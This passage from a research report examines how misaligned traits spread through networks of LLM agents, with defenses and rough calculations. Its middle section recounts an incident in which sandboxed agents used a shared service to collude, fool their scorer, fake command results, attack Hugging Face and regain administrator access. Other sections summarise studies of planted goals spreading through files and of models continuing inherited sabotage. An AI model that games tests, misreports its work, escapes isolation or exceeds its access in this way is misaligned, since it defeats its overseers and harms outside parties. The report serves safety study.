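On the network with hubs, the critical mass varies more than tenfold, but its share of link ends hardly varies. Every link in these simulations was equally likely to be used, so an agent with 50 links had ten times as many encounters as an agent with five. A few hubs can therefore supply as many encounters with the rival word as peripheral agents making up a third of the population. This calculation compares medians, and individual word pairs may follow the pattern less closely.

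If it does hold, a hub's power comes from how much it communicates. An orchestrator that must divide a fixed number of messages among its workers would have less of an advantage than its number of links suggests, as in the model of a fixed sender budget. But in a star, an orchestrator that takes part in every exchange has half of all link ends, however many workers there are. Each worker in the 13-agent system has about 4%. None of the networks that Passaro and colleagues tested was this centralized, so their percentages don't apply directly to a star.

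The critical mass varied widely between conventions. With the committed agents at the hubs, the mean critical mass was 9%, three times the median, because some conventions were much harder to overturn than others. In seven conditions with committed agents in the least connected positions, the convention changed only when the entire population was committed.

### Why fully connected tests can mislead

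A test in which every agent can meet every other cannot show the effect of position, because all positions are the same. It can also give the wrong critical mass for agents placed at random. The next table compares the fully connected network with the even network. The favored word is the one a fully connected population normally settles on.

| Model | To overturn the favored word: fully connected | Four links each | To overturn the other word: fully connected | Four links each |
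|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In a population of Phi-4 agents with four links each, 10 to 13% of the agents would be enough to overturn a convention. A developer who tested the model in a fully connected population might put that threshold at a quarter.

Fixed neighbors probably account for this. If 10% of agents are committed and everyone can meet everyone, each agent hears the rival word from a committed agent in about a tenth of its encounters. With four fixed neighbors, about 5% of agents have at least two committed neighbors and hear the rival word at least half the time. Those agents can switch first and then influence their own neighbors. Passaro and colleagues showed mathematically that an even network behaves like a fully connected one if the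 links are constantly reshuffled, so the difference must come from meeting the same neighbors repeatedly.

The pattern was reversed for Llama's favored words, and there was no consistent trend for QwQ's. In six of nine word pairs, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn Llama's less favored word, so the wiring could make almost no difference. On two other pairs, Llama populations abandoned one of the words without any committed agents.

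These agents also had an unusually simple task, in which they chose between two words, gave no reasons and remembered only five encounters. Flint and colleagues found that the main effects of group size persisted when agents added short justifications, but nobody has repeated the measurements of critical mass with agents that do real work. The result about position will probably carry over best to such agents, because it held for every model and has a simple explanation.

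### Hierarchies with a faulty worker

A hierarchy puts more agents between one worker and another. With 13 agents and a 30% chance of spreading across each link, a trait that starts with one worker has a 9% chance of reaching a given teammate through their shared leader. It has a 0.8% chance of reaching a given worker on another team, because it has to pass through two leaders and the top manager.

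The best-known experimental support for hierarchies comes from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The study tested six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, two for each of three structures. In the linear systems, each agent passed its work to the next. In the flat systems, agents wrote back and forth as equals. In the hierarchical systems, an agent, such as a judge presiding over two debaters, judged or criticized the work of others.

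They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They then measured performance on programming, math, translation and the evaluation of other models' answers. On average, performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, without explaining the difference.)

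Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent, which receives several versions of an answer from agents doing the same task. If so, the benefit comes from comparing answers and would disappear in a hierarchy where each worker has a different job. The six systems also differed in size, roles and instructions, so wiring alone may not explain the ranking. In some cases, an inserted error improved performance because it prompted another agent to ask for a correction that also fixed an older mistake.

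In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues put faults only in agents that did the work, such as coders or debaters, and never in the judge. They also tested faults higher up in two of the six systems. Camel's coding score was 25.3 with a fault in the agent giving instructions and 29.3 with a fault in the agent following them. MetaGPT's was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Both systems scored lower when the fault was higher up, which fits the asymmetry of a hub, but each gap amounts to only seven or eight of the 164 problems. Neither system was among the hierarchical ones, so the 5.5% figure is little evidence of what happens when the fault is at the top.

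### Hierarchies with a broken link

The ranking reverses when the faults are in the messages between agents rather than in the agents themselves. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced such faults, for example by deleting or corrupting messages. In more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, flat systems still succeeded 53.0% of the time under these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

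Nearly all of this difference came from the last handover, when evidence goes to the agent that verifies the result or makes the decision. When that message was lost, the flat design's success rate was more than 66 percentage points higher than the other two designs'. Faults at earlier stages made a difference of less than one point. Zhou and colleagues explain that the flat design usually had a second route for the evidence.

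Although this result concerns a lost message rather than a trait, it shows why the judge in the experiments by Huang and colleagues could overrule a faulty debater. The judge also heard from a sound debater, whereas a manager with only one source for each part of the work has nothing to compare. The narrow links that keep a trait from crossing a hierarchy also limit the evidence that might correct it.

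### Does central coordination reduce errors?

Kim and colleagues measured "error amplification" relative to a single agent in several designs, and the results seem to strongly favor a hub. The factor was 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, 5.1 for a hybrid that added links between workers, 7.8 for agents that debated as equals, and 17.2 for independent agents.

The independent agents exchanged no messages, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The design with the highest figure was therefore the only one in which no trait could spread between agents. In this comparison, the orchestrator adds a check on the workers' mistakes rather than a barrier between the workers.

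*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) works out how much such a check could help. Suppose that *n* agents handle separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability *p*, and a single surviving error ruins the result. If the hub catches each error with probability *d*, the result fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If four agents each have a 10% error rate, the system fails 34% of the time without a hub and 10% of the time with a hub that catches three-quarters of errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares this model with the factors of 17.2 and 4.4, whose ratio of about 3.9 would imply that the hub caught roughly three-quarters of errors.

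But the two quantities are different. Kim and colleagues estimated the factor of 17.2 from the text that the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. In the model, adding agents can multiply the failure rate by at most the number of agents. Most of the teams they tested had no more than four agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates in such a team. Their measure based on completed tasks gave factors of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

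The hub had much less of an advantage in the overall results. Teams with an orchestrator failed 53.7% of tasks, compared with 52.3% for debating teams, 63.0% for independent agents and 53.4% for single agents. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

Breaking errors down by type gives better evidence that hubs catch mistakes. Logical contradictions occurred at a rate of 9.1% with an orchestrator, 11.5% in debates and 16.8% among independent agents. Failures to use earlier information occurred at rates of 8.3%, 11.2% and 24.1%, respectively. Whether work was checked at all seems to have mattered more than whether a central agent checked it. In a separate web-browsing test, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse for models from all three developers, so a capable hub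 did not make up for weaker workers.

### Two communities and a bridge

Separating agents into groups may not help if the harmful behavior appeals to all of them. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents running on Qwen2.5 7B play six games for 20 rounds each. The agents could not send messages, but each learned how the group as a whole had done in the previous round and what any agents it was linked to had chosen.

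In three of the games, what attracted individual agents was broadly good for the group, but in the other three the two conflicted. In the public-goods game, for example, each token an agent contributed returned five tokens to the group as a whole but only half a token to the agent. Agents earned less in this game when they saw more of each other, because they mostly imitated low contributions. Total earnings, with early rounds counting for more, fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 when every agent saw every other.

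Ilami and Heydari then arranged 40 one-way links in four ways. One network had hubs, one gave every agent a similar number of links, one mixed the agents thoroughly, and one, the "barbell", joined two tight communities by a bridge. In all three games with a conflict, agents in the barbell earned the least, 13 to 33% less than those in the best network. The network with hubs had the highest average in each of these games, though its lead was less clear. In the other three games, the arrangement made little or no difference.

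The barbell is a modular network, not a hierarchy. It has no manager to assign or collect work, and the members of each community watch one another closely, whereas workers on the same team in a strict hierarchy don't read each other's output. The result therefore applies more directly to organizations where teammates share their work freely but teams have little contact than to strict hierarchies.

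In such a system, a narrow bridge between teams can stop a trait that starts in one from reaching another, but it doesn't help if both develop the same behavior on their own. Free-riding arose in these games without anyone introducing it, because every agent faced the same temptation and ran on the same model. Similarly, when coding teams all face a faulty test, agents can discover the cheat without seeing anyone else use it.

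The reason the barbell did worse than the other networks is less clear. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each community reinforced its own bad habits while the single bridge let in too little information about the rest of the population. But every agent also received the summary of the whole group's results, so some of that information still reached them. Clustering, modularity and the speed of mixing also changed together across the four networks, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the experiment had only 12 runs per network in each game, all on one small model.

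The network with hubs performed well, which is consistent with the finding that hubs are the best place for an attacker. The hubs in these games were ordinary agents that could adjust to what the group was doing, while the committed agents in the naming game never changed their word.

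## Spread through shared records, files and memory

Having few direct links between two teams limits spread only if nothing else connects them. Teams often also share a code repository, a task list or a memory store, and every agent that reads it is exposed to what all the others have written there. A hub-and-spoke system, or a set of supposedly separate runs, can then behave like a fully connected group. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. In simulations of personal assistants connected only by the files their users exchanged, each early adopter of a planted goal passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others.

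### What a shared file does to the wiring

In the hub-and-spoke system of 13 agents, each worker reads only the hub's output. If all 13 also read and write one notes file, each can receive output from the other 12, and the spectral radius rises from 3.46 to 12, the same as in the fully connected group. Such a file would also fully connect 13 separate runs that otherwise have no links. The record of teammates' code in Vaid's experiments was a shared store of this kind.

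*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows these links by drawing files as points in the graph alongside agents. An arrow runs from a file to each agent that reads it, and from an agent to each file it writes. For example, a path might lead from a report to Alice's assistant, then to a summary it writes, and then to Bob's assistant. A diagram of only the messages between agents would show no connection between the two assistants.

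A file can also spread a trait after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. Suppose that one new agent per round reads an adopter's output and has a 10% chance of adopting the trait. If the output is available only during the five rounds the adopter is active, the adopter produces 0.5 new adopters on average and the trait dies out. If the adopter leaves a note that new agents read for 30 rounds, it produces three on average and the trait can spread, even though each reader is no more likely to adopt it.

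Earlier agents can also influence later ones in this way, even if they never run at the same time. The influence runs only forward in time, because an agent that has finished can't read what later agents write. As in a one-way pipeline, the trait never returns to an agent that passed it on, but each new batch of agents is exposed to it.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can attack a program through a specified flaw. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but they all installed software from the same internal service. Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) use the messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct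 what happened next. They investigated for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations.

The main message board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 had posted 1,953. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11. The agents mostly shared ways to fool the program that scored their work. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

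A mistaken belief drove much of this activity. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the cheat would have earned full marks. The agent that started the board passed the belief on to a newcomer, which then organized days of work on getting around the supposed check.

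If every participant had read every other participant's messages, the board would have created about 1.4 million one-way links. But the list of messages soon grew so long that agents set up inboxes, and about 25,000 messages had a named recipient. The agents were building a sparser network on top of a board that anyone could read.

The participants were a small and unusual share of the agents that OpenAI had launched. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. One of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Most participants had probably been looking for a way to cheat before they read a single message, so the size of the board is a poor measure of how many agents started looking because of it.

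### Copying and separate invention

The inboxes are the clearest evidence of copying, because the transcripts show what an agent had read before it acted. On July 9, one agent created an inbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first inbox. Eight hours after that, an agent found a new inbox about seven minutes after it was created, noted that it would follow the convention, and made its own. Wijk and colleagues found no earlier case that was clearly copying. Someone who only counted inboxes would have mistaken at least one separate invention for spread.

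Agents also copied a method for faking the recorded results of their own commands. At least three agents seem to have found such a method before the agent whose version spread, although the reconstructed times may be slightly off. The version that spread came with ready-to-use code and instructions, which the earlier ones apparently lacked. At least 30 agents had faked a result by the end of July 9 and at least 96 by July 13, nearly all in small tests. A difficult method may spread only after an agent has written it up for others.

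Why so many agents joined the attack is less clear. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent showed that a key step worked. This rise resembles the effect of an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, and one agent gave its peers' behavior as part of its reason: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But news of the breakthrough would have made the attack more attractive to each agent even if no other agent had joined. There was also no comparison group that had the same tasks but lacked the board, so the 90% can't be read as the rate at which agents picked up the behavior from the board.

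### Deliberate coordination

A hierarchy developed on the board even though every agent had equal access to it. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that started it gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while the newcomer was active, and many recipients delegated parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

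Some of these assignments asked agents to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. An agent that agrees is responding to a request rather than copying others, and it may never have seen another agent do the same thing. A single message from a coordinator can be enough to spread behavior this way, so models that count how many neighbors show a trait don't describe it.

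But orders explain only part of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The model labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and they did most of their analysis with AI agents that were often unreliable. Still, the labels suggest that most agents joined because they had the same problem and thought the attack might solve it.

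### What outlasted the board

Agents had been leaving one another notes in the same service since May, during training, before the board existed. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the use of improvised channels like this one. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased every message. Two days later, agents on a model trained in the period of the earlier notes found a new way to leave them. They could not have copied the practice from the erased messages, so the model had probably learned it in training.

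Later agents could also pick up practices and access from what earlier agents had left in the shared store, without having to run alongside them. On July 13, some agents began adding digital signatures to important messages because others had posted under the wrong name. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and began signing messages too. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

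### How many others each adopter reaches

Influence is much easier to trace in a simulation. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had private memories and could not message one another. Their users exchanged ordinary files, such as reports and calendars, and asked the assistants to read, write or edit them. The experimenters planted a goal in a few files, along with text meant to make assistants remember it and pass it on. An assistant counted as an adopter once it had saved the goal to memory or written a file containing it.

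The largest simulations had 30 assistants, three planted files and about 190 tasks over up to 60 steps. Each of four models ran in three settings.

| Model | Assistants that adopted | Average passed on by agents that adopted by step 15 | Average passed on by agents that adopted in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
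| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The figures for early adopters are the closest to a reproduction number, because most assistants had not yet adopted the goal. The later figures are lower partly because fewer assistants were left to convert and late adopters had less time to convert them. With only 19 to 30 early adopters per model, the differences between models are uncertain. One Kimi-K2.6 agent converted 19 others, and without that agent the model's figure would be about 1.4.

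These numbers come from planted text that the experimenters had tuned for each model so that it would spread, and outside help kept the text intact as it moved from file to file. In a separate test without that help, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the goal and the means of spreading it reached only 21% of assistants. The main obstacle was the first step, since the planted file passed both on to at least one assistant in only 38% of runs. Where the goal started to spread, it faded mainly because assistants that adopted it left the text out of the files they wrote, omitting it from 32% of files at the first handover and about 65% at the next two.

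In the large simulations, the goal spread much like a simple contagion. Of the 286 adopters that had not started with a planted file, 90% adopted the goal from the first file they read that was known to carry it. In smaller groups, assistants that read such a file adopted the goal 69% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 100% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the time. Spread was limited mostly by how often assistants came across an affected file.

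### A few agents do most of the spreading

Among agents that adopted the goal by step 30, with about 20 steps left to pass it on, 43% converted no one. The 20% that converted the most agents caused 62% of the onward conversions. Some of this unevenness would arise by chance. If all adopters were equally likely to convert others, and converted one agent on average, the top 20% would still cause about half of the conversions.

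For some models, conversions were spread more unevenly among agents than chance would explain, but apparently not for others. When late adopters are included, the top 20% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents caused 49% of conversions, and no Luna agent converted more than three others. For the other three models, the top 20% caused between 65% and 80%. The three agents that spread the goal furthest converted 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read agent in its run.

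Being widely read made little difference to whether an agent adopted the goal. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually adopted it. An agent's position mainly affected how early it was exposed and how far it then spread the goal, which matches the role of a hub in simple contagion.

In the smaller groups, however, network measures such as density and clustering hardly predicted how far the goal spread. Those groups had at most 12 assistants and all used random connected networks, so the result can't show how a chain would compare with a star.

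### Files that keep converting readers

The median time between an agent adopting the behavior and the conversions it caused was 9 steps for GPT-5.6 Luna and 10 for the other models. This delay mostly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant a turn. Adoption grew steadily, by about one agent every two steps, rather than accelerating as it would if every adopter could reach new readers immediately.

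Most conversions happened soon after an adopter wrote a file, with a median delay of three steps, but some files kept converting readers for far longer. In one run, a file written at step 5 converted 14 readers over the next 41 steps. Those readers and the agents they went on to convert made up 22 of the 30 adoptions. In another run, a chain of adoptions stalled for 23 steps and then started again, because its files were still in circulation.

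A goal planted in a shared file can also spread after one agent resists it, because other agents can still read the file. In a chain of messages, one resistant agent keeps the goal from reaching any agent after it. In one run, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistant read a planted file and did not adopt the goal, but three others read the same file later and did. Those three and the agents downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 adopters.

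### Testing whether misconduct continues

Researchers have begun to test what an agent does when it takes over work in which another agent has misbehaved. They give a model a history containing misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what its developers or users intend, and record whether it continues the misconduct, corrects it or ignores it. In one such test from the UK AI Security Institute, the history shows an agent sabotaging research. Preliminary results suggest that leading models sometimes continue the sabotage.

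A researcher working with the institute has proposed a framework that extends these tests to six routes:

- an unfinished run that the model takes over
- the summary that replaces a long history when it no longer fits in the context
- memory files
- shared code
- messages from other agents
- web pages

The same misconduct may affect a model differently depending on the route by which it arrives. A model may treat a summary as instructions and a memory file as its own experience. In shared code, an agent could leave a list of small changes that each look harmless but together weaken a monitoring system. A test that used only unfinished runs would miss these differences.

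The results are hard to interpret because models are increasingly able to tell when someone else wrote their supposed history. A model that continues the misconduct may also just be playing the role it was given.

Another question within this framework is how many handovers a behavior can survive. In Vaid's experiments, a single handover of written notes alone removed most of the effect of a cheat that had been accepted earlier.

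## Correction, resistance and removal

Developers cannot always change a system's wiring, and they may not know all of it if agents also share files. Spread also depends on how readily agents adopt a trait, how long they pass it on, and how often they relapse after correction. Halving the chance of adoption can lower the reproduction number as much as removing half the links, while still letting agents share useful work. But agents can be much less resistant when they take over another agent's work. In one experiment, models that did harm in at most 5% of ordinary tasks did so in 40 to 95% of cases when they inherited another agent's unfinished misconduct. Removing the original source often fails to stop the spread, because the agents it has already converted keep passing the trait on.

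### Three quantities

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, calculate the reproduction number from three things: how often an adopter's output reaches others, how quickly adopters recover, and how likely a recipient is to adopt. Suppose that an adopter reaches *c* agents per round and transmits for *d* rounds on average, and that each exposure converts the recipient with probability *q*. Then

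R = q × c × d

Their formula has no term for relapse, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that a corrected agent returns to the trait with probability *r*, perhaps because its notes still contain it, and then transmits for as long as before. On average it goes through 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) periods of transmission, so

R = q × c × d / (1 − r)

If an adopter reaches two agents per round for five rounds and converts 15% of them, R is 1.5 without relapse. Halving either the chance of adoption or the time spent transmitting lowers it to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. But if the quicker correction is superficial and half the corrected agents relapse, R returns to 1.5. (An agent that picks the trait up again from a neighbor counts as a new adoption, not a relapse.)

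### Halving adoption or removing half the links

When each link has one chance to transmit, halving that chance has the same average effect as removing each link with probability one-half. In the fully connected group of 13 agents, with an initial chance of 0.3 per link, either change lowers the average number of adopters from 11.6 to 7.3. The drop is modest because many routes remain. In the hub-and-spoke system, the average falls from 1.47 to 0.51.

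When each link carries many messages, removing links works better than reducing each message's chance of passing on the behavior. Over 30 messages, halving that chance from 5% to 2.5% lowers the chance that at least one message succeeds only from 79% to 53%, while removing half the links eliminates half the routes.

In other respects, lowering adoption is usually better than removing links. Removing any link from a chain, a star or a strict hierarchy cuts off part of the system. If senders divide a fixed budget among their recipients, removing links does not lower R, and if agents respond to the share of their neighbors with a trait, removing links can even help the trait spread. Lowering adoption also protects agents on links that nobody knew about. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where early adopters converted 1.3 to 2.1 others, halving adoption would have brought R below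 1 for three of the four models and close to 1 for the fourth.

These calculations assume that agents become more resistant only to the harmful trait. An agent that trusts other agents less in general will also ignore their corrections.

### How a rare failure could become a collective one

Wu and colleagues divide a collective loss of control into three processes. It begins with an accidental "mutation", in which an agent departs from its instructions without having seen a bad example. Contagion follows if other agents receive its plan and act on it. Self-correction occurs when an affected agent recognizes the problem and stops. Quarantining or resetting an agent also stops it from spreading the behavior, but doesn't show that the agent can correct itself. An agent that recovers in either way can still be affected again.

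Rare mutations become likely in a large system. If an agent goes wrong in one of every 100,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such mutation in 100,000 independent decisions is 63%. Making mutations rarer reduces how many occur but not how far each one spreads, so the two risks need separate tests. Wu and colleagues tested two requirements for contagion: a path between agents and a recipient that acts on what it receives.

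The researchers examined 14 setups for running agents on public tests, looking for paths between runs, and tried out a few of the setups. The coding tool mini-SWE-agent gives each run its own software environment, called a container, but by default the containers shared a network, and one could read newly created text from another. Turning off the receiving container's network access blocked this. In Harbor, another tool for running such tests, each run had its own network, and the same kind of attempt failed. The researchers supplied the address and used no AI models, so the probes show that a link exists but don't show whether agents would find it.

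### Resisting a request and resisting inherited work

Wu and colleagues tested receiving models in 20 simulated scenarios, such as issuing refunds and handling medical data. In each one, a version of Qwen with weakened refusals had begun a prohibited task and was about to take the harmful step. Another model then received this history, presented as its own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". In a comparison run, the receiving model got the harmful request directly. The table shows how often the receiving model carried out the prohibited action.

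| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model's refusal of a harmful request therefore poorly predicts how it will treat the same goal when work on it is already under way. Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, and the gap between the last two columns is statistically clear only for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. Zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

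The content of the history seems to have mattered more than its length. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories short, DeepSeek V4 Flash never did harm, even when about three-quarters of the text remained. With the complete history, which included the harmful action ready to execute, it did harm in 85% of runs. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 22 runs in which the shortened history ended with a complete action, but in none of 38 that ended partway through reasoning or ordinary text. A handoff that passes on findings but no pending actions might therefore be safer, although Wu and colleagues did not test one.

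With shortened histories, DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm, but it didn't recover either. It never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 of 60 runs and left the rest unresolved. A developer who counted only harmful actions would have mistaken this for resistance.

If these rates applied to real handoffs and every converted agent passed the misconduct on, R would reach 1 when each adopter reached about 1.2 recipients on DeepSeek V4 Flash, or 2.5 on GLM-5.3 Flash. But the experiment covered a single handoff of a constructed history. Wu and colleagues did not measure onward transmission or recovery times, and they don't claim to have shown an outbreak. They recommend that recipients recheck whether an inherited action is authorized, and that developers train models to reject misleading plans from earlier agents. Neither recommendation has been tested in their setup.

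### Reminding agents of their initial traits

Contact with other agents can also change a model's apparent dispositions. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents play five rounds of games in which an agent could gain by betraying or failing to trust the others. Before and after each game, the researchers asked an agent whether it agreed with statements that reflect traits such as agreeableness or Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others).

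In the uniform groups, all three agents had the same neutral but competitive instructions. In the mixed groups, one agent had neutral instructions, another was told to value cooperation, and the third was told to win by any means, including lying. The neutral agent became more antisocial on two of the four models. On Llama 3.3 70B, its Machiavellianism score rose by 36 percentage points in the mixed groups and by 6 points in the uniform ones, though the smaller rise was statistically unclear. On DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose by 25 points in the mixed groups and 14 in the uniform ones. Qwen2.5-72B became less Machiavellian in both settings, and gpt-oss-120b barely changed on this trait. The uniform groups show that the games themselves can change a model, so only the difference between the two settings is evidence of the malicious player's influence.

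Chang and colleagues then tried two methods to prevent the drift. One repeated the agent's original instructions during the game. The other added reminders of traits the agent had shown beforehand, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." The table shows the change in Machiavellianism in the mixed groups, in percentage points.

| Share of turns with intervention | DeepSeek: instructions only | DeepSeek: with reminder | Llama: instructions only | Llama: with reminder |
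|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +25 | – | +36 | – |
| 25% | +41 | +26 | +50 | +39 |
| 50% | +34 | +11 | +41 | +17 |
| 75% | +43 | +10 | +54 | +23 |
| 100% | +38 | −2 | +45 | +4 |

Repeating the instructions made the drift worse at every frequency. A likely reason is that they described the agent as "a competitive game player" and did not mention kindness or honesty. Repeating instructions that state the desired values might work better.

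The reminders nearly eliminated the drift when they appeared on every turn, and more than halved it when they appeared on half the turns. When they appeared on a quarter of turns, they worked better than repeated instructions but no better than doing nothing. These results favor frequent reminders, although the comparison is imperfect because the 25% and 75% conditions included only one of the three games.

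The experiment measured answers to a questionnaire, not whether the changed agents went on to influence others. It suggests a way to lower adoption but does not show how much R would fall. The method also depends on the model having good traits to begin with, since reminders would reinforce harmful traits equally.

### Treating converted agents separately

An agent that a malicious agent has persuaded can persuade others, even though it is not malicious itself. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) let attackers act for one round before applying a defense. When they dealt only with the attackers, the share of agents giving wrong or harmful output after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks on memory, and 30% higher for attacks through tools, than when they also dealt with the agents the attackers had persuaded.

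Their defense, INFA-Guard, uses a trained detector that looks at what agents say, how their messages change between rounds and who their neighbors are. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trustworthy agent. It has a language model rewrite the latest replies of suspected converts, so those agents and their links stay in place. G-Safeguard, an earlier system, cuts the links of agents it flags. The table compares the two on GPT-4o-mini agents with random links, after three rounds.

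| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers to commonsense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading answers to math problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| False information in memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful tool use | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing correction with removing links. The two systems also detect attackers differently, but when the researchers removed one component of INFA-Guard at a time, removing the replacement and rewriting weakened the defense most. The defense also worked in groups of 20 and 50 agents without retraining. In the larger groups, it cut the share of affected agents from 17.3% to 9.2%.

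Part of the benefit may come from the rewriting model, GPT-4o, which is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents and was instructed to give the correct answer. The detector also requires labeled examples of attacks and at least one round of messages. It would probably help less with a cheat that many agents discover independently, because there would be no original attacker to find.

A false belief can persist after its source is gone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, gave agents private memories and a shared set of web pages, then introduced made-up claims. Acceptance barely fell after the agents promoting the claims stopped, because the pages and memories remained. The weather claims similarly persisted after their committed agents were gone. Interventions reduced acceptance from 84.4% to as low as 27.8%,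 and targeted corrections worked better than general precautions. The comparison gives corrections an advantage, because they can name the false claim, while precautions have to work before anyone knows what the claim will be.

### Corrections that last

Deleting an error from an agent's history can make matters worse if its effects remain elsewhere. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value partway through a planning task and had another model take over. A note that identified the error and gave the right value raised the share of the next few entries that the new model got right to 66%, from 51% with an equally long note without useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong value in the plan,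 the share fell from 50% to 44%. One possible reason is that the new model treated the step as already finished.

Deleting an error from an agent's notes can correct the agent if the error exists only there. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent had written that it should build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them. After the researchers deleted every mention of this belief, the agent built taller towers. Both studies measured task performance, not spread, but they suggest that correcting an agent also requires correcting the files and work it will read next.

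Researchers have studied relapse much less than adoption. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory placed it in the wrong room. One update corrected the location, but a later update made it wrong again. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test of the tool Wink in everyday use. The test counted an agent as recovered only if the misbehavior did not return within 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. A similar test on groups of agents could supply the missing estimate of *r*.

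### Where checks do the most good

A check lowers adoption on the links it covers, so its value depends on the wiring and on where the trait starts. The table shows this for the 13-agent systems, assuming a 0.3 chance of transmission per link and a check that blocks three-quarters of transmissions. The figures are calculated averages, not experimental results.

| Check | Adopters if a worker starts it | Adopters if the hub or top manager starts it |
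|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke: none | 1.29 | 3.60 |
| Hub-and-spoke: on what the hub receives | 0.32 | 3.60 |
| Hub-and-spoke: on what the hub sends | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy: none | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Hierarchy: on what leaders receive from workers | 0.17 | 1.71 |
| Hierarchy: on what the manager receives | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| Hierarchy: on what the manager sends | 0.60 | 0.43 |

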